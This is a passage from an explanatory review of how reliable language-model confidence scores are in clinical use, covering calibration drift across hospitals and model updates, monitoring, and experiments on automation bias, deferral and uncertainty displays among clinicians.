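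For a rare condition, a doctor should still see the least certain cases despite the fall in AUROC, because these are often the patients most likely to have it. The harm comes from accepting the remaining "absent" answers as safe. For serious conditions, a hospital should therefore measure the share of affected patients whose cases its threshold doesn't send for review, as well as the error rate among accepted answers.

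Unfamiliar patients pose a similar risk. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, said in an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave such patients the same numeric confidence as textbook cases. The interview includes no published figures to support this. Testoni and Calixto measured differences between specialties and question types, and recommend choosing or combining models according to their strengths in each.

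### New hospitals, later months and model updates

Recalibration can fail badly when the patients change, as it did for the kidney-disease classifiers on their second dataset. Even a simple change in how common a disease is can do this. If $p$ is a calibrated probability of disease at the first hospital, where a share $\pi$ of patients have it, and the share at the second is $\pi'$, the correct probability there is

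$$p'=\frac{rp}{rp+1-p},\qquad r=\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If 20% of patients at the first hospital have the disease but only 5% at the second, a prediction of 80% at the first should be 46% at the second. An evaluation that reported only AUROC would miss the problem because the ranking of patients doesn't change.

The formula assumes that patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. If so, staff who know the share of patients with the disease at each hospital can correct the scores without labelling every case. The correction doesn't work if the second hospital's doctors use different abbreviations, or if a new note template leaves out a finding that the model relied on.

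Calibration can also drift at a single hospital. The model that coded Portuguese death certificates was about six percentage points less accurate on certificates from later months. If its average confidence had stayed the same, previously calibrated scores would have become about six points too high on average.

A model update can change how closely confidence scores match accuracy, even when the patients stay the same. On Tahermazandarani and colleagues' original 500 questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 12.5 points higher than its accuracy, while GPT-5's was 1.9 points lower. If a hospital subtracted 12.5 points to correct GPT-4o's scores and kept that correction after switching to GPT-5, the new model's adjusted scores would average 14.4 points below its accuracy.

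The switch would also change the share of errors that a threshold catches. About 83% of GPT-4o's errors had confidence above the study's high-confidence threshold, compared with 20% of GPT-5's. The newer model's errors were easier to catch, but the hospital could not have known that without testing it. These results come from exam questions and two separate models, and a provider's smaller updates may change scores less.

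### What monitoring can detect

Hospitals can track some warning signs without labelling any outputs, such as the average score, the acceptance rate and the share of records with missing tests. These would reveal a sudden change like GPT-5's fall from 0.81 to 0.69. But they could be misleading for a model like Llama-3-8B, whose confidence rose when the right answer was no longer available, because that rise would look like an improvement on a dashboard.

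Rerunning a fixed set of labelled cases after every change of model or prompt is a better test of the software. The patients are the same each time, so any difference larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the system. For the same reason, the test can't detect a change in the hospital's patients.

Auditing recent outputs can detect both kinds of change, but random audits are poor at finding missed cases of rare diseases. In the invented example, a random audit of 100 accepted answers would contain two of the 18 missed patients on average, and about one audit in eight would contain none. An auditor who found two would calculate an error rate of 2% and could not tell from it that the system misses more than a third of the patients with the condition.

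A hospital can find that out by checking the model's earlier output for every patient who later received a confirmed diagnosis. In the example, reviewing the records of all 50 patients would reveal the 18 misses. But this works only for patients who are eventually diagnosed, and by then the delay may already have harmed them.

### A test that changes one thing at a time

Most of the studies above change the answer options or the conversation, and few compare a relevant change with an irrelevant one. A better test would start with recent hospital cases whose diagnoses clinicians have confirmed, and make several versions of each:

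| Change to the case | What a good score should do |
|---|---|
| Remove a finding that decides the diagnosis | Fall by as much as accuracy falls |
| Remove a finding that doesn't matter | Stay the same |
| Reword the request | Stay the same |
| Add an objection without new facts | Stay the same |
| Add a test result that contradicts the diagnosis | Fall, unless the model changes its answer |

Removing an irrelevant finding would show whether a model responds to the missing information or to signs of editing in the record. Clinicians would have to agree beforehand on which findings matter. Researchers should compare stated confidence, token probabilities and sampling agreement on the same cases, because a score that fails one of these tests may pass another.

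They would also choose a threshold at one hospital and apply it unchanged at a second hospital, at the first hospital six months later, and after a model update. In each setting, they would report the acceptance rate, the error rate among accepted outputs and the share of patients missed for each serious condition. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would take about 1,100 labelled accepted outputs per setting. If the error rates stayed within the agreed limit in every setting, hospitals could reasonably share thresholds and recheck them with small audits. Otherwise, every hospital would need its own labelled cases, and new ones after each update.

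## How clinicians respond to scores, abstentions and errors

Even a confidence score that was reliable at every hospital would protect patients only if clinicians acted well on it. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis from a model or dismiss a right one. When a model assesses a case but gives no answer, the doctor has to decide alone, knowing that the model abstained. Researchers have tested these situations mostly with written or simulated cases.

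### Automation bias in medicine

Human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The bias can lead a pilot or doctor to follow a wrong instruction from a machine, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, measured how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which they believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

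| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost 37 percentage points. These figures don't predict what would happen in a screening clinic, because the AI product didn't exist, no patient depended on the ratings, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in systems that clinics use. Rarer errors could lessen the problem, or worsen it by giving radiologists less reason to be suspicious. The table compares results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones, so part of each gap may be the benefit of good advice.

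A smaller experiment tested how readers perform when AI misses a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But the result should concern any hospital that accepts high-scoring "no disease" answers, because nothing on the screen would lead the reader to look again.

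Some of this may have little to do with AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according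 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received flawed advice. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

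If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three that contained them, the adjusted drop on those three was about 28 points. But no group worked without GPT-4o, so some of that drop may be due to the second group not getting good advice. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them.

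*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) presents a way to separate automation bias from ordinary error. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, the doctors saw diagnoses suggested by an assistant based on GPT-4o. In the other 120, the suggestions were hidden from the doctors, but the researchers could still check whether the doctors reached the same diagnosis as the assistant.

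| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The doctors matched 57% of the wrong suggestions when they saw them and 40% when the suggestions were hidden, presumably because some cases mislead doctors and models in the same way. The difference of about 17 points is a better estimate of automation bias than the full 57%, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and the adjusted confidence interval runs from −3 to 37 points.

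Showing doctors a right suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 18 points, almost the same increase as for a wrong suggestion. The doctors seem to have moved toward the suggestions about equally in both cases. They still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than not. After adjustment, the share of consultations in which one of their first three diagnoses was right rose from 62% to 75%. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors couldn't use other reference tools. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

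Other clinical software has produced similar errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. Their confidence in their decisions was unrelated to whether the software was right, so asking them how sure they felt would not have exposed its errors.

### What happens when software withholds its wrong predictions

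One way to reduce the harm from wrong advice is to hide the advice most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, since revised) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians chose treatments for patients in an online survey based on 45 real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide.

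Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A conventional classifier, not a language model, read the chest X-ray and other patient data and gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more meant that the disease was likely.

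Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions for six more patients, and 134 to see them with the probably harmful ones withheld. The screen showed the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. Before they could continue, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

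The main results cover only the predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Missed treatments still rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. Overall accuracy still fell from 62% to 55%, but that change was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one in acute respiratory failure.

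Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, despite the check on their understanding. If so, those clinicians should also have given fewer unneeded treatments. The rate of unneeded treatment hardly changed, but its confidence interval, 19% to 68%, is too wide to rule out a fall. They also suggest that the visible predictions drew attention away from the withheld disease. A clinician who sees high scores for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia may settle on heart failure and stop looking for other causes. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred.

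#### Why this matters for simulations

Researchers often estimate the value of deferral by taking past decisions that clinicians made without AI and using them wherever the model would have deferred. This assumes that a clinician who receives a deferral acts as if there were no AI.

Suppose a model defers on 1,000 treatment decisions, and treatment is needed in 500 of them. A simulation using the experiment's no-AI rates would predict 155 missed treatments, but the rates under deferral give 210. The simulation would also predict 200 unneeded treatments, close to the 205 under deferral, so checking only for overtreatment would not reveal the underestimate of missed treatments. A hospital that uses a reviewer's catch rate to set a review threshold should therefore measure that rate with the deferral notice on the screen.

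In the experiment, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change from baseline. The order doesn't affect the comparison between the two randomized groups, in which withholding lowered unneeded treatments from 55% to 41% and left missed treatments about the same.

The filter also used the patients' true diagnoses, which a working system would not have. It selected 28 of the 135 predictions to hide. About 10% of those were right, compared with 91% of the remaining 107. A filter based on confidence scores would probably hide more right predictions and show more wrong ones. Jabbour and colleagues chose this design to isolate how clinicians react to a deferral. The result is more worrying because of it, since clinicians missed more treatments even with a filter better than any hospital is likely to have.

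### Showing people the confidence score

Software can show how uncertain an answer is and leave the decision to the user, instead of hiding doubtful answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how detailed that information should be. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. The participants all had a degree, but none had a medical job. Before deciding whether to accept an answer, participants could follow links or search the web.

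| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model, all answers | Agreed with the model, wrong answers | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 57% | 65% |

No display made people significantly more accurate. Shading the uncertain words made them agree with the model more often, perhaps because most of the text looked reliable. A single percentage for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but not significantly less likely to agree with the model.

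With a score for each reasoning step, participants checked fewer answers but targeted the wrong ones better. They clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Participants who saw these scores searched the web for 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while those who saw no uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. More detailed scores may therefore help people choose what to check, but also make them feel that less checking is necessary.

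The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities and the others from verbalized confidence, and each display used different graphics. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that overconfident scores limited the benefit, so people might still do better with well-calibrated ones.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with written explanations outside medicine. In each of their tests, the AI was right on six of ten questions. On visual puzzles, people who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while those who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2%. The differences between the forms of support narrowly missed statistical significance. On logic questions from a law-school entrance exam, the explanations did better:

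| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI errors they corrected | Their overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who were shown the probabilities scored below 60%, the result they would have got by accepting every answer. A displayed score is little help to users who cannot judge the question independently.

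For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy was 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. Because the calculation was made after the experiment, it needs a new test. It also assumes that people would answer their questions in the same way if the program handled the others, and a similar assumption failed in the deferral experiment.

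Neither of these experiments tested clinicians. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw scores from 0 to 100, and wrong predictions still misled them. But no group saw the predictions without scores, so it is unclear whether the scores made the harm smaller or larger. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors examining the lower oesophagus sometimes changed their decisions incorrectly after wrong AI guidance. It didn't test a confidence display but recommends investigating whether one would change how far doctors follow the AI.

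### Learning to correct a misleading score

Someone who uses a miscalibrated score every day might learn to adjust for it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 online participants, who weren't recruited as clinicians. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw moving dots, an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence in that judgment. They then guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out.

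The dot counts were actually equal, so people could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence scores were centred correctly, too high, too low or reversed. When the scores were reversed, high confidence meant a wrong answer.

| Scores | Right guesses, rounds 1–10 | Right guesses, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
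| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into $v$, the chance that the person thinks the AI is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. Both change after each round, depending on how surprising the result was. At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so $b$ alone determines the person's belief. In the group shown scores that were too high, $b$ started at 0.62, so people read 50% as about 65%. By the end it was −1.9, and they read 50% as about 13%.

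People can learn to correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, but reversed scores were much harder to correct. Among participants shown reversed scores, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. On average, those who failed to learn had stopped responding to the score.

Doctors would find it much harder to learn when a model is likely to be wrong. The experiment's participants saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds and learned of each one immediately. If a hospital's model were right 98% of the time, a doctor would need about 1,250 cases to see as many errors, and might never find out about some of them. The experiment also made right and wrong answers unusually easy to tell apart: a perfect learner could have predicted which were right 97% of the time. Even after a doctor had learned a model's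 error patterns, an update could change them.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. In these experiments, participants saw how an AI classified each patient and what happened with or without a treatment. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and they suspect that participants assumed it made no errors.

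Software can recalibrate scores before anyone sees them, so each doctor doesn't have to learn the adjustment through mistakes. Even a doctor who mentally corrected the scores perfectly would achieve no more than this recalibration.

### Evidence that clinicians don't simply copy

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for copying in real clinics. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot. The chatbot took the patient's history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, and consultations fell from 4.4 minutes to 3.1 among patients who used the chatbot on their own.

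Tao and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell the specialists' notes on chatbot patients from their notes on the others, and it did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors weren't directly adopting the chatbot's content.

The comparison of the two sets of notes involved patients with real illnesses and is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is much weaker evidence against automation bias because it didn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot usually suggested what the specialist would have concluded anyway, the notes would look alike even if the specialist followed most of its rare errors. The specialists also didn't ignore the chatbot's reports. After their shifts, 63 of the 111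 named the preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists in another experiment rarely changed their minds, even when they were wrong and the AI was right. In those cases, they switched to its answer only 139 of 1,384 times (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 487 of 569 times (86%). Relying too little on the AI was therefore the more common mistake, with 1,245 missed corrections compared with 82 right answers given up.

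In that experiment, a warning that made the dermatologists more sceptical would have prevented few errors and might have stopped them from making many corrections. The physicians who used CORA, the assistant that cites its sources, adopted right advice far more often. The studies differ in their tasks, software and participants, so neither gives a general rate of overreliance. A hospital has to find out which problem its staff have before it chooses a remedy.

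### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from images and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. A single diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points, and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

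Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave one diagnosis. When it gave a list, its first diagnosis was right in 65%. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after adjustment for whether the advice was right. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from it in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

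When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists gave that same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% for wrong advice in the other formats. This was unexpected, because a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. But GPT-4 made different errors in each format, on only four to seven of the 20 cases, so a few especially misleading cases could explain much of the gap.

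The evidence for training is weaker. The course in Pakistan didn't prevent harm from wrong advice. In the deferral experiment, missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used clinical decision support before and by 13 points among those who hadn't. Experience may teach clinicians what a deferral means. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant. They suggest formally training clinicians that a deferred disease still needs consideration. A hospital could test this training cheaply with simulated cases.

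Software could also withhold every prediction for a patient when its confidence about one disease is low, so that the other predictions don't draw attention away from that disease. In an earlier conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people saw either all of the AI's input or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. But withholding everything would also deprive clinicians of some correct predictions, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't test it.

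Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians override the software and how well they perform without it. Nobody has yet validated these measures as safety indicators. A falling override rate could mean that the software has improved or that staff have stopped checking it, so a hospital would also need to audit some of the outputs that clinicians accepted.

### A randomized trial in working clinics

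A trial that could settle how clinicians respond to scores would use a current language model, real patients and the model's own errors. Researchers would assign each clinician to one group for the whole trial, because seeing scores for some patients could change how a clinician treats others.

| Group | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | No AI output, while the model runs in the background |
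| 2 | Every output, without a score |
| 3 | Every output, with a score recalibrated on local cases |
| 4 | Outputs above a threshold, and a deferral notice for each of the rest |
| 5 | No output at all for a patient if any score is below the threshold |

Comparing the first group's decisions with the hidden outputs would show how often unaided clinicians make the same errors as the model. Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of the score. The last two groups would test whether partial deferral leads clinicians to miss treatments. Unlike Jabbour and colleagues' filter, the threshold would use only the model's confidence score.

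Physicians who didn't know the group assignments would determine the correct diagnoses after follow-up. The researchers would report missed and unneeded treatments separately, along with the time each clinician spent and how often clinicians rejected correct outputs. They would also need to count diseases that neither the model nor the clinician initially noticed.

The trial would have to be large because model errors are uncommon. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept would take about 390 wrong outputs in each group. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, each group would need about 7,800 outputs, and more because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. A trial of this size is feasible, since MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, enrolled more than 100,000 women.

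If clinicians who saw scores accepted fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, hospitals would have good reason to display the scores. If scores helped only when software used them to decide what to show, hospitals could hide them from clinicians. If missed treatments rose again under deferral, hospitals would have to account for that harm when setting a threshold, or have the software show nothing for those patients.
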